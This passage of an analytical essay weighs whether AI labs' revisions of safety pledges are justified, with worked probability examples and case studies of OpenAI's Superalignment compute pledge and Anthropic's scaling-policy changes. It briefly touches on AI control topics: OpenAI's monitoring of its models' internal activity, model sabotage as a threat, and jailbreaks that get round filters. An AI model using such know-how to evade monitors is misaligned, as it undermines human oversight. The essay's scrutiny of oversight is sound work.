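Opportunistic cuts tend to come just before the obligation takes effect or just before a launch, when the lab most wants the compute, while honest cuts follow the evidence, which can arrive at any time. Timing is therefore stronger evidence when the lab launches models less often. If it launches one every twelve weeks, an honest cut has a one-in-four chance of falling within the three weeks before a launch. If opportunistic cuts fall there three-quarters of the time, the likelihood ratio of honest to opportunistic is 1 to 3. With a launch every six weeks, honest cuts would fall there half the time, so the ratio could be no stronger than 1 to 2 even if every opportunistic cut fell there.

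The timing of a change can make a justified revision look opportunistic, or the reverse. Labs test their models most heavily just before a launch, so honest evidence for revising a commitment may also emerge then. An opportunistic lab that plans ahead can weaken a commitment a year before launch, when nobody is paying attention. Stelling and colleagues point out that the difficulty of telling adaptation from weakening may matter most near a high-stakes deployment decision, when outsiders have the least time to judge.

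The size of a cut is often easier to judge than the motive. A lab might cut safety research from 40 to 25 percent of its compute because a new method makes the research more efficient. If the method saves three-eighths of the compute, the lab can still do as much safety research as before. If it saves only a fifth, the lab needs 32 percent, so the method supports only 8 points of the 15-point cut. Even those 8 points assume that the lab should do no more safety research than before, although the research now takes less compute. An opportunistic lab chooses the share it prefers, so it will often cut more than its evidence supports. But a careful opportunistic lab will exaggerate the evidence to match the cut, or split the cut into several smaller ones.

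A lab's justification for dropping a commitment is more believable if the lab replaces it with an equivalent one, because the replacement usually takes about as much money and effort, which an opportunistic lab is trying to save. Outsiders should ask whether the replacement guards against the same danger. For example, a new monitoring team is welcome, but it doesn't replace research on deceptive models. The money and effort involved are an imperfect guide, since a better method can protect people with less of both, and a lab can spend a lot on something useless.

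### Testing the developer

If a lab believes the reason it gives for a change, that reason should also affect what it does elsewhere, while a reason made up for an announcement need not. For example, a lab that says competition forced it to drop a commitment should welcome a law that binds its competitors.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found inconsistencies of this kind at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It concluded that their leaders offered reassurance that didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. This was a judgment by the institute and its reviewers, and inconsistency is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. A large company's lobbyists and researchers can disagree without anyone lying, and a lab might oppose a bill because it is badly written.

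Like reviewers, outsiders should also look for signs that the lab would have tightened its pledge if the evidence had pointed the other way. Often no evidence has pointed that way, so the lab's record can't show what it would have done. A lab that pledged *at least* 40 percent can also do more without rewording its pledge, so any tightening may not appear in the text.

One way around this is to ask the lab for a conditional promise, such as agreeing to go back to 40 percent if an outside team can't reproduce the saving within three months. A lab that is 90 percent sure of its method has a one in ten chance of having to go back. A lab that knows it has exaggerated would expect to go back most of the time, so it has much more reason to refuse. An honest lab might also refuse if it thinks three months is too short for a fair replication.

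### From signs to a probability

The next example uses invented ratios to combine some of these signs for the cut from 40 to 25 percent. Before looking at any evidence, an outsider thinks the cut is as likely to be justified as opportunistic, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each observation then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio, justified to opportunistic | Odds afterward | Probability that the cut was justified |
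|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50 percent |
| The cut came three weeks before a launch | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 25 percent |
| No criterion written beforehand covers the reason | 1 to 2 | 1 to 6 | 14 percent |
| A reviewer confirms the evidence | 6 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50 percent |

Without a reviewer, the outsider should think the cut was probably opportunistic. A favorable review only brings the outsider back to their initial estimate, because it has to offset two bad signs.

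A ratio of 6 to 1 requires a fairly good reviewer, such as one who confirms 90 percent of honest claims and 15 percent of false ones. A reviewer who confirms 80 percent of honest claims and 20 percent of false ones gives a ratio of only 4 to 1, which raises the probability that a claim is honest from 14 to 40 percent. If the better reviewer refused to confirm the claim, that probability would fall from 14 to about 2 percent.

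Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent within each hypothesis. Among honest cuts, those made just before a launch must be no more likely than others to lack a written criterion, and the same must hold among opportunistic cuts.

This could easily be false. Suppose 40 percent of honest cuts lack a written criterion and 80 percent of opportunistic ones do, which gives the ratio of 1 to 2. But tests before a launch may produce results that no drafter foresaw. If 80 percent of the honest cuts made just before a launch also lack a criterion, an outsider who knows the timing learns nothing more from the missing criterion. The probability is then 25 percent without a reviewer and 67 percent with one.

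The reviewer's verdict can overlap with the other signs too. If the reviewer was more skeptical of the lab's claim because of the launch, an outsider who also multiplies by the timing ratio counts the launch twice. Reviewers can help by stating whether they based their conclusion only on the technical evidence.

The starting odds matter as much as any of the signs. An outsider who started out thinking the cut was three times as likely to be honest would end at 33 percent without a reviewer and 75 percent with one. A developer's past changes are an obvious source of better starting odds.

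### Judging a record of changes

Suppose a lab has changed its safety commitments eight times, and at least seven of the changes loosened them. If each change were independent and equally likely to tighten or loosen the commitments, this would happen 3.5 percent of the time (9 cases out of 256). Honest changes may not fit those assumptions, so the low probability doesn't by itself show that the lab acted opportunistically.

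A lab that knows little when it writes a pledge may deliberately make it too strict, then loosen it as it learns. Several changes can also come from one decision. If the eight changes came in two revisions, each of which moved every commitment in the same direction, they count as only two coin tosses, and the chance that all eight were loosenings is one in four. The size of each change also matters, because a lab that makes seven cuts of 2 points and one increase of 14 has loosened its pledge seven times out of eight but left it as strict as it was at the start.

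An outsider therefore needs to know how often AI developers loosen their commitments in general. In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described to NPR listeners a study that seemed to show this, the Future of Life Institute's index. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Evidence collection ended on 3 June, and no company scored above C+.

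The index reports that four of nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally as their models approached dangerous capabilities. But the index advises four of the other five to publish a full safety framework, so they had little to weaken. Of the five companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks, four had weakened or dropped their pledges.

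Neither figure shows how often companies loosen pledges rather than tighten them, because the index doesn't compare the two. Google DeepMind, for example, also extended its framework to cover manipulation and the use of models inside the company. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the graders share its concerns. These views could affect the grades more than the finding that a particular pledge changed, which anyone can check against the documents.

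Zhu's comparison is closer to what an outsider needs. Across twelve revisions by seven developers, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 percent) loosened them. If each change has a 75 percent chance of loosening a commitment, at least seven out of eight changes will do so 37 percent of the time, so such a record is quite ordinary.

However, the 75 percent figure excludes the 173 new commitments that the revisions added. If an outsider counts these as tightenings, only 48 percent of all changes were loosenings, and the chance that seven or more of eight changes would be loosenings falls to about 3 percent. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether a new promise makes up for a weaker old one. Companies also differ a lot. Meta's 2026 revision, for example, loosened 11 existing commitments, tightened 13 and added 57.

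Language models did much of the coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. Zhu also counted a change as a loosening if it loosened a commitment in one respect and tightened it in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70 percent, so they don't explain the pattern.

Zhu infers no motive from these figures. The 75 percent covers every company, including any that were reneging, so it isn't the rate at which honest companies loosen their commitments. If half of the changes were opportunistic and 90 percent of those were loosenings, then 60 percent of the honest changes must have been loosenings for the overall rate to be 75 percent. The next table gives the likelihood ratio for a record of exactly seven loosenings in eight changes if opportunistic labs loosen 90 percent of the time.

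| How often honest changes loosen | Likelihood ratio, justified to opportunistic |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 to 12 |
| 60 percent | 1 to 4 |
| 75 percent | 1 to 1.4 |

The same record is strong evidence against the lab in the first row and almost none in the last, so an outsider who doesn't know the honest rate shouldn't rely much on it. The record becomes more informative if the lab keeps loosening its commitments after several corrections in the same direction, because an honest lab would by then have learned to promise less. An outsider who uses the record to set the starting odds for a new cut must leave that cut out of the record.

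### When rivals did not follow

Competition is the hardest reason to judge because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the change was justified. Suppose a lab follows through on a pledge to devote a larger share of its resources to safety or to slow its capability research, then drops the pledge when its rivals don't do the same. The lab says a fact has changed that determines how much good the pledge does. Its critics reply that the pledge was supposed to hold despite competitive pressure.

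*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supports the lab's case. It models three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, and Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent. A common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff would lower that chance to 6 percent. If one lab adopts the same restraint alone, the others cut their share only to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction it would get from the common rule. A lab that kept a promise to slow down, hoping others would join, would therefore make most of the sacrifice for about a quarter of the benefit.

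A lab's restraint could even make its rivals speed up. In Gan's model, when three labs compete, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Stelling and colleagues also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which argues that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

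Critics can use the same model. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. That gap exists on the day the labs sign, so their later wish to speed up is predictable. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their safety policies once the policies became inconvenient, because investors and compute suppliers wouldn't tolerate commitments that cut into returns.

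Restraint by one lab isn't always futile. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that would both lose everything in a disaster. Under some conditions, one firm can pause alone and still benefit, because its rival also wants to avoid the disaster. Under other conditions, the only outcome is that both race forever. So a lab that calls its own restraint pointless has to show which conditions apply.

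How large a cut the rivals' refusal can justify depends on what the lab expected when it signed. Suppose the best safety share is 45 percent if rivals follow and 20 percent if they don't. A lab that thought they were 80 percent likely to follow would reasonably pledge the weighted average, 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 20 = 40 percent. If they then don't follow, the lab has learned something important and can honestly cut its share to 20 percent.

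A lab that gave rivals only a 20 percent chance of following should have pledged 25 percent. If it pledged 40 percent, either it thought rivals mattered less than it now says, or it promised more than it thought right. It expected them to refuse, so their refusal can't be the reason for a large cut. Forecasts or board papers from the time of signing would show how likely the lab thought its rivals were to follow. If those records no longer exist, outsiders can check whether the lab asked rivals to make matching pledges and announced its own as a first step.

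This ground for revision is also stronger for a promise to slow down than for a promise to do safety research. A promise to slow down works largely by changing how fast the whole industry moves, whereas safety research helps even if no rival has made any commitment.

Outsiders can also judge the change by what the lab offers next. If competition is really the reason, the lab should be willing to restore the pledge once specific rivals take specific steps and an outsider confirms it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support in 2026 for the option of a pause, but only if many companies in several countries stopped at the same time. None offered to go first. The proposals also left open what would start or end a pause and who would decide, so outsiders cannot test whether the companies mean it.

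### The cost of a wrong verdict

Outsiders can mistakenly accept an opportunistic cut or condemn an honest one. If they accept an opportunistic cut, people lose safety research, and other labs learn that a plausible excuse is enough to get out of a pledge. If they condemn an honest cut, the lab may have to keep using compute where it does less good, and it may make only vague pledges afterward or none at all. No leading developer appears to have a reallocation pledge in force, so discouraging labs from making one does real harm.

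If both errors are equally harmful, the best response to an uncertain verdict is between accepting the cut and enforcing the full pledge. Suppose that the best share is 25 percent if the example cut was justified and 40 percent if it wasn't, and that harm grows with the square of the distance from the best share. If the cut is 50 percent likely to be justified, holding the lab to 40 percent and accepting 25 percent each give an expected harm of 112.5. A share of 32.5 percent halves that. If the cut is only 14 percent likely to be justified, the best share is about 38 percent, nearly the whole pledge.

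Splitting the difference encourages a lab that wants to cut a commitment to 25 percent to ask for a cut to 10 percent. Any compromise should therefore start from the cut the evidence supports rather than the one the lab requested.

Wrongly insisting on the full share is also easier to correct than wrongly accepting the cut, because the lab can come back with better evidence. By Gan's square-root rule, the lab loses at most about six days of capability progress during a 60-day wait. If outsiders wrongly accept the cut for those 60 days, the public loses more than three weeks' worth of the promised safety compute. The lab also holds the evidence, so it is usually fair to keep the old share in force until the lab has made its case.

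At 14 percent, employees, customers and governments have good reason to ask the lab to restore the share and submit to a review, but not yet to accuse it of lying, because that accusation would be wrong about one time in seven. A journalist can accurately write that the lab hasn't shown that the cut was justified. At 50 percent, with the reviewer's support, a smaller temporary cut is reasonable within the sample pledge's limits. Steps that are hard to undo, such as resigning or canceling a contract, require more certainty than requesting documents.

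If the lab refuses the review, that is evidence too. Suppose 80 percent of honest labs would agree to a confidential review, but only 20 percent of opportunistic ones would. An opportunistic lab would then be four times as likely to refuse as an honest one, so a refusal lowers the probability that the cut was justified from 14 to 4 percent.

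## The case of OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI made the only well-documented promise to devote a share of compute to safety. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. They hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years.

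OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in its announcement. At the top, it wrote that it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it wrote that it was dedicating that compute "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The sentence after the first version invited researchers and engineers to join, so the pledge also served as a recruiting offer.

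### What a fifth could mean

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody had set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, or 5 percent a year. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Some outsiders, including the South China Morning Post, read the pledge more generously still, as meaning that the project would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

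A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 supply 100 units of compute a year, and the company's total compute doubles every year. OpenAI would then have 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the four years of the pledge, or 1,500 in total.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
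| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20 percent |
| A fifth of the 2023 compute, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3 percent |
| 5 percent of the 2023 compute, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3 percent |
| The same 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3 percent |

The most generous reading of the pledge requires 15 times as much compute as the least generous, but the words "secured to date" rule it out because they fix the base in July 2023. On every other reading, the pledged compute becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total over time. A fifth of the 2023 compute, for example, is 20 percent of the total in the first year but only 2.5 percent in the fourth.

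I think the most natural reading is that the project would get a fifth of the 2023 compute every year. Companies secure chips, and a project given a fifth of the chips for four years can use them the whole time. The pledge comes to 5 percent a year only if "the compute we've secured" means a single year of the chips' output and a fifth of that is spread over four years. Nothing in the announcement suggests this.

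The pledge runs until July 2027, so OpenAI has about seven months left to deliver. On the reading that requires the least compute, it could supply all 20 units in the last year by giving alignment research its whole fleet for nine days. If its compute had doubled every six months instead, as in Gan's main scenario, just over a day would be enough. Leike posted when the team started that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). That was true in 2023, but by the fourth year the same amount would be a much smaller share of OpenAI's compute.

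### What people say happened

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike also wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other work in the company.

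On 21 May, Kahn cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. According to these people, executives routinely turned down the team's requests for more, even though its total budget was far below the promised level. The team published a well-known experiment on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, but one person said the shortage blocked more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

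Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the team lost its most influential advocate, but another said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the shortage is harder to explain as a response to new evidence, because OpenAI would have had almost no time to learn anything between making the pledge and falling short of it.

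In a letter dated 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honor its commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on AI safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was. According to NDTV (2024), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon also wrote that the pledge had always covered safety efforts across the company, but he gave no figure for the compute delivered so far. Altman then posted that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

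According to Tech Brew, a *New Yorker* profile of Altman reported in April 2026 that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. The profile draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, and the figure could come from either.

These claims don't all have the same support.

| Claim | What supports it |
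|---|---|
| OpenAI promised a fifth of its 2023 compute to superintelligence alignment | OpenAI's own announcement |
| The team was sometimes short of compute | Leike, on the record, and five unnamed people |
| The team never got close to 20 percent, and executives refused its requests | About half a dozen unnamed people who spoke to Kahn |
| Nobody defined how to calculate the 20 percent | One unnamed person |
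| The team got about 1 to 2 percent, on old chips | The *New Yorker*, as reported by Tech Brew |
| The pledge covers all safety work, and OpenAI is keeping it | Statements by Kwon and Altman, without figures |

The unnamed people stayed anonymous because some feared for their jobs and others for their equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements then allowed it to take back from anyone who criticized the company. (Altman said he hadn't known about that provision and that OpenAI had never used it.) But the half a dozen people were all close to one small team, and they probably talked to each other and shared the same grievance, so their accounts shouldn't be treated as independent. They were also much better placed to know what the team received than what other teams were spending on the same problem. Their account is good evidence that the Superalignment team got much less than a fifth, but weaker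 evidence of what the whole company spent on the problem.

### Applying the tests

OpenAI denies that it ever changed the pledge, so it can't easily defend a shortfall as a justified revision. The tests for judging a revision still help interpret the company's 2024 explanation.

The announcement listed no grounds for reducing the compute. It said research priorities would "evolve substantially", but this referred to the problems the researchers would study, not the amount of compute they would get.

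OpenAI also offered no new evidence that superintelligence was less dangerous or easier to align than it had thought. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closest to giving a reason after Leike resigned, when they described an approach with much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. That could be a sensible change of method, but they didn't present it as a reason to provide less compute than the company had promised. In the *New Yorker* profile, Altman defended changing his mind by saying that the field changes "extremely quickly", but that defense would excuse almost any broken promise in AI.

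The evidence from timing is mixed. OpenAI gave its company-wide interpretation ten weeks after Kahn's article, and only after senators had asked. If executives had always understood the pledge this way, they could have said so in May, when Kahn asked for comment. But OpenAI had just lost two senior scientists and may have had other reasons to stay quiet, so I wouldn't put much weight on the silence. More importantly, part of the interpretation predates the criticism. The 2023 announcement called the Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but added that the company expected many teams to contribute.

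The purpose does look new, because the compute was for "superintelligence alignment" in 2023 and for safety in general in 2024. The original announcement distinguished the two, describing the team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and other risks. Suppose that existing work already used 5 units of compute a year in the example above. If it counts, and the pledge means 5 percent of the 2023 compute each year, OpenAI could have kept its promise without giving safety work any more compute.

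A modest gain in efficiency cannot explain the reported shortfall. To do the planned research with 1 or 2 percent of the compute instead of 20, the team would have needed methods 10 to 20 times as efficient, and nobody claims that it had them. If the pledge meant 5 percent a year, the team got between a fifth and two-fifths of what it was due. The team's allocation would have been on schedule only if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year.

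OpenAI continued other safety work after closing the team, which counts as a partial replacement. But testing the next model before release guards against a nearer danger than the one the pledge addressed, so it replaces superintelligence research only to the extent that its findings also apply to much smarter systems.

### OpenAI's best case

The best defense of OpenAI is that its announced research plan would have needed most of the compute at the end. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. The team's twenty-five people might not have known what to do with a fifth of OpenAI's chips in 2023, and leaving chips idle just to meet the percentage would have been wasteful.

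This defense is consistent with the four-year period and the reported 1 to 2 percent. It fits the refused requests less well, because a team that keeps asking for more chips evidently has uses for them. OpenAI might have refused because it was saving the compute for later, but then managers would probably have told the team when to expect it, and according to Kahn's source they didn't.

The other good argument is that useful alignment research happened elsewhere in the company, such as the work on monitoring a model's written reasoning, which Pachocki gives as an example. If some of that work counts toward superintelligence alignment, the Superalignment team's budget understates what OpenAI spent on the problem. Outsiders can't estimate by how much, and a company could use the same argument to count nearly any research as safety research.

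OpenAI has also acted on bad news since then, as when it paused training in August 2026. The pause makes it more believable that the company changes course for safety reasons, but it doesn't show where the compute went in 2023 and 2024.

The Superalignment team very probably got much less compute than the announcement led its recruits to expect. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has broken the pledge, because the company could have been meeting a weak version of it through other teams, and on the weakest version it has until July 2027 to fulfill it.

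### The records that would settle it

OpenAI probably has most of the records needed to check delivery. An auditor would need to know how much compute the company had secured as of 5 July 2023, and whether this included chips on order. Quarterly budgets would show how much compute each team was due to receive, and job logs would show how much it used and on which chips. The pledge covers four years, or 16 quarters, and OpenAI should already have budgets for about 14 of them.

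Those records would not settle the scope of the pledge. The best evidence on that would be a document from before May 2024, such as a budget memo or board paper, that counted other teams' safety work toward the 20 percent. If OpenAI always understood the pledge as company-wide, somebody should have been tracking that total, because without it the company could not have known in 2024 whether it was keeping its promise.

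Measuring research activity isn't beyond OpenAI. It has tracked the number of experiments per researcher since January 2025, Fortune (2026) reported.

### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI's later statements about resources for safety mostly describe effort. In August 2026, it wrote that it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research and would move safety and alignment jobs to its new, more secure research systems first. In September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI invests "heavily" in a range of approaches to alignment. Neither statement gave a share of compute. According to the newsletter thezvi, Altman said in August that the company had "shifted a lot of compute", which could mean 2 percent or 20 percent.

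OpenAI has given numbers only for other commitments. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it commits $7.5 million to a fund for outside researchers. This is welcome, and anyone can check with the fund whether the money arrived, but it doesn't affect how OpenAI divides its own compute.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described a new system for monitoring its models during research. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used to run the monitored models. This figure could be confused with the 2023 pledge, but the two match only by coincidence.

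The overhead is 20 percent of the inference that the system monitors, not of all OpenAI's internal inference, as Heath (2026) points out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. If monitored inference takes 10 percent of OpenAI's compute, the overhead is 2 percent of the total, rising to 8 percent if monitored inference takes 40 percent.

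eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* compares the cost to dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to policing other models. Even in a cluster that did nothing but monitored inference, the share would be a sixth, since every 100 units of inference need 20 units of monitoring.

Monitoring is valuable, but it is a safeguard on OpenAI's research rather than research into aligning superintelligence. If OpenAI doubled its monitored training, it would also need about twice as much monitoring compute, so a safety share that included monitoring would rise partly because capability research had expanded.

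The company-wide interpretation of the pledge might allow OpenAI to count monitoring anyway. In the invented example, the company has 800 units of compute in the fourth year. If an eighth of that went to monitored inference, the monitoring would use 20 units, enough to fulfill the smallest version of the pledge without any experiments on superintelligence alignment. OpenAI hasn't claimed that monitoring counts, but nothing it said in 2024 rules that out.

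### A version that outsiders could have checked

OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute with a few more sentences in 2023. The following version keeps the most natural reading of the pledge:

> The chips that we own or have on order on 5 July 2023 can supply C standard chip-hours a quarter. In each of the 16 quarters from 1 October 2023, we will use at least a fifth of C for research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Research on that problem by any team counts, but work on the safety of current products does not. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, we will publish the percentage of C that we used, after an outside auditor has checked it against our job logs.

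OpenAI could give the auditor the value of C on the day of the announcement and keep it secret from rivals. Standard chip-hours give less credit for older chips. The auditor would also need a written definition of which research counts, with examples of borderline cases.

If OpenAI wanted to wait for its automated researcher, it could have published a rising schedule. In the invented example, 5, 10, 20 and 45 units over the four years total 80, the same as 20 units a year. A team that got little in the first year would have known what to expect in the second.

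This version promises no more compute than the original, and the amount still shrinks relative to the company. But OpenAI would have had to publish its first figure by the end of January 2024. If the team was getting 1 or 2 percent and nobody else was doing much of the same research, the shortfall would have been public more than three months before Leike resigned.

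## The case of Anthropic's scaling policy

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic has never promised a share of its resources to safety, but the case is still useful to anyone judging a reallocation pledge, because Anthropic explained itself far more fully than OpenAI did over its 20 percent pledge. If outsiders can't judge this change, they will probably struggle to judge one that a lab explains in a sentence. Anthropic published the old and new wording, a log of changes and its reasons, and the employee who led the revision wrote a long defense of it.

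### The promise and its nine versions

The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy appeared on 19 September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. ASL-3, for example, was for models that could help people with modest expertise make biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organization GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

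Anthropic's promise always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic greatly widened the exception, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. Williams and Freund found this clause in a footnote, and many readers evidently missed it.

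Anthropic (2026) lists most of the versions on its policy page.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready, with a narrow exception |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals' behavior; full tests every six months instead of three; a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | More thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
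| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Weaker ASL-3 requirement on theft by insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No unilateral pause; a safety roadmap and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the company's outside trustees to request reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
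| 3.4 | July 2026 | The latest rules on risk reports and their outside review |

Several of these revisions both loosened and tightened the policy, so counting them as one or the other wouldn't help much. With version 2.0, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it doubled the interval to six months. Extending a deadline just after missing it looks opportunistic, but Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and argued that the shorter interval pushed its teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness.

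### The security footnote of May 2025

ASL-3 included a standard for protecting model weights from theft. At first, the only insiders explicitly outside its scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a very capable government had recruited or coerced. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that ASL-3 protections were in place.

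Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticized the change the day after the release. He objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement about a week before the company had to meet it.

Anthropic called the revision "minor" and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The ASL-3 threat from biological weapons involves large numbers of people using a model without its filters. Anthropic argued that this is more likely to happen through jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around the filters, than through theft of the model's weights. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. For models that automate AI research, it said the main danger was sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

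Anthropic's argument is reasonable but incomplete. One thief who put the weights online would give everyone a model without filters, so the number of employees who could steal them matters less than Anthropic suggests. The company already knew in October 2024, when it last clarified which attackers the standard covered, that jailbreaks were common and that few employees could steal weights. It cited no discovery from the seven months between that clarification and the revision.

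How strongly the timing of the revision counts against Anthropic depends on how often honest corrections come just before a launch. The October standard had been in force for 219 days when Opus 4 came out. If an honest correction was equally likely on any of those days, it had about a 4 percent chance of coming in the last eight. If an opportunistic lab would wait until then 80 percent of the time, the timing is about 22 times as likely under opportunism as under honest correction. But honest corrections also cluster before a launch, because that is when staff compare the text with what they have built. If half of them come in the last eight days, the timing is only 1.6 times as likely under opportunism.

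Holden Karnofsky, whom Williams and Freund name as the leader of the later rewrite, has since said that people at Anthropic disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even skilled technical staff with authorized access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought it didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders. So the amendment did settle a real confusion, as Anthropic's defenders might say, but it did so by removing the part that would have been hardest to deliver by 22 May.

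Anthropic offered nothing in exchange for the narrower standard, and no outsider reviewed the reasons before the change took effect. It did publish the amendment with the changes marked. The deadline probably influenced the decision, though the added danger may have been small. A lab that thought its standard was muddled could have announced the release under the old wording and said which part it didn't meet.

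### The next level that stayed undefined

Critics raised a related complaint about the same launch. Anthropic had originally promised to define its tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, so the tests for ASL-4 should have existed before it built an ASL-3 model. Anthropic withdrew the promise on 31 March 2025, 52 days before it announced ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic's stated reason was that dangerous capabilities don't fall into discrete levels, so it made more sense to review the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs and split the AI research threshold in two. Anthropic can therefore argue that it did some of the promised work in another form. Critics can answer that a list of worrying capabilities isn't a set of tests, and that the safeguards for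 the higher levels remained vague. Anthropic conceded the last point in 2026, when it wrote that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and beyond "largely undefined".

Anthropic openly stated the withdrawal in the policy's changelog. But the summary on its policy page described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new duty to review thresholds, while leaving out the promise that duty replaced. Someone who relied on the summary would have thought Anthropic had only added a commitment.

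### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old design no longer worked.

Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed a danger threshold, but often it couldn't tell. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

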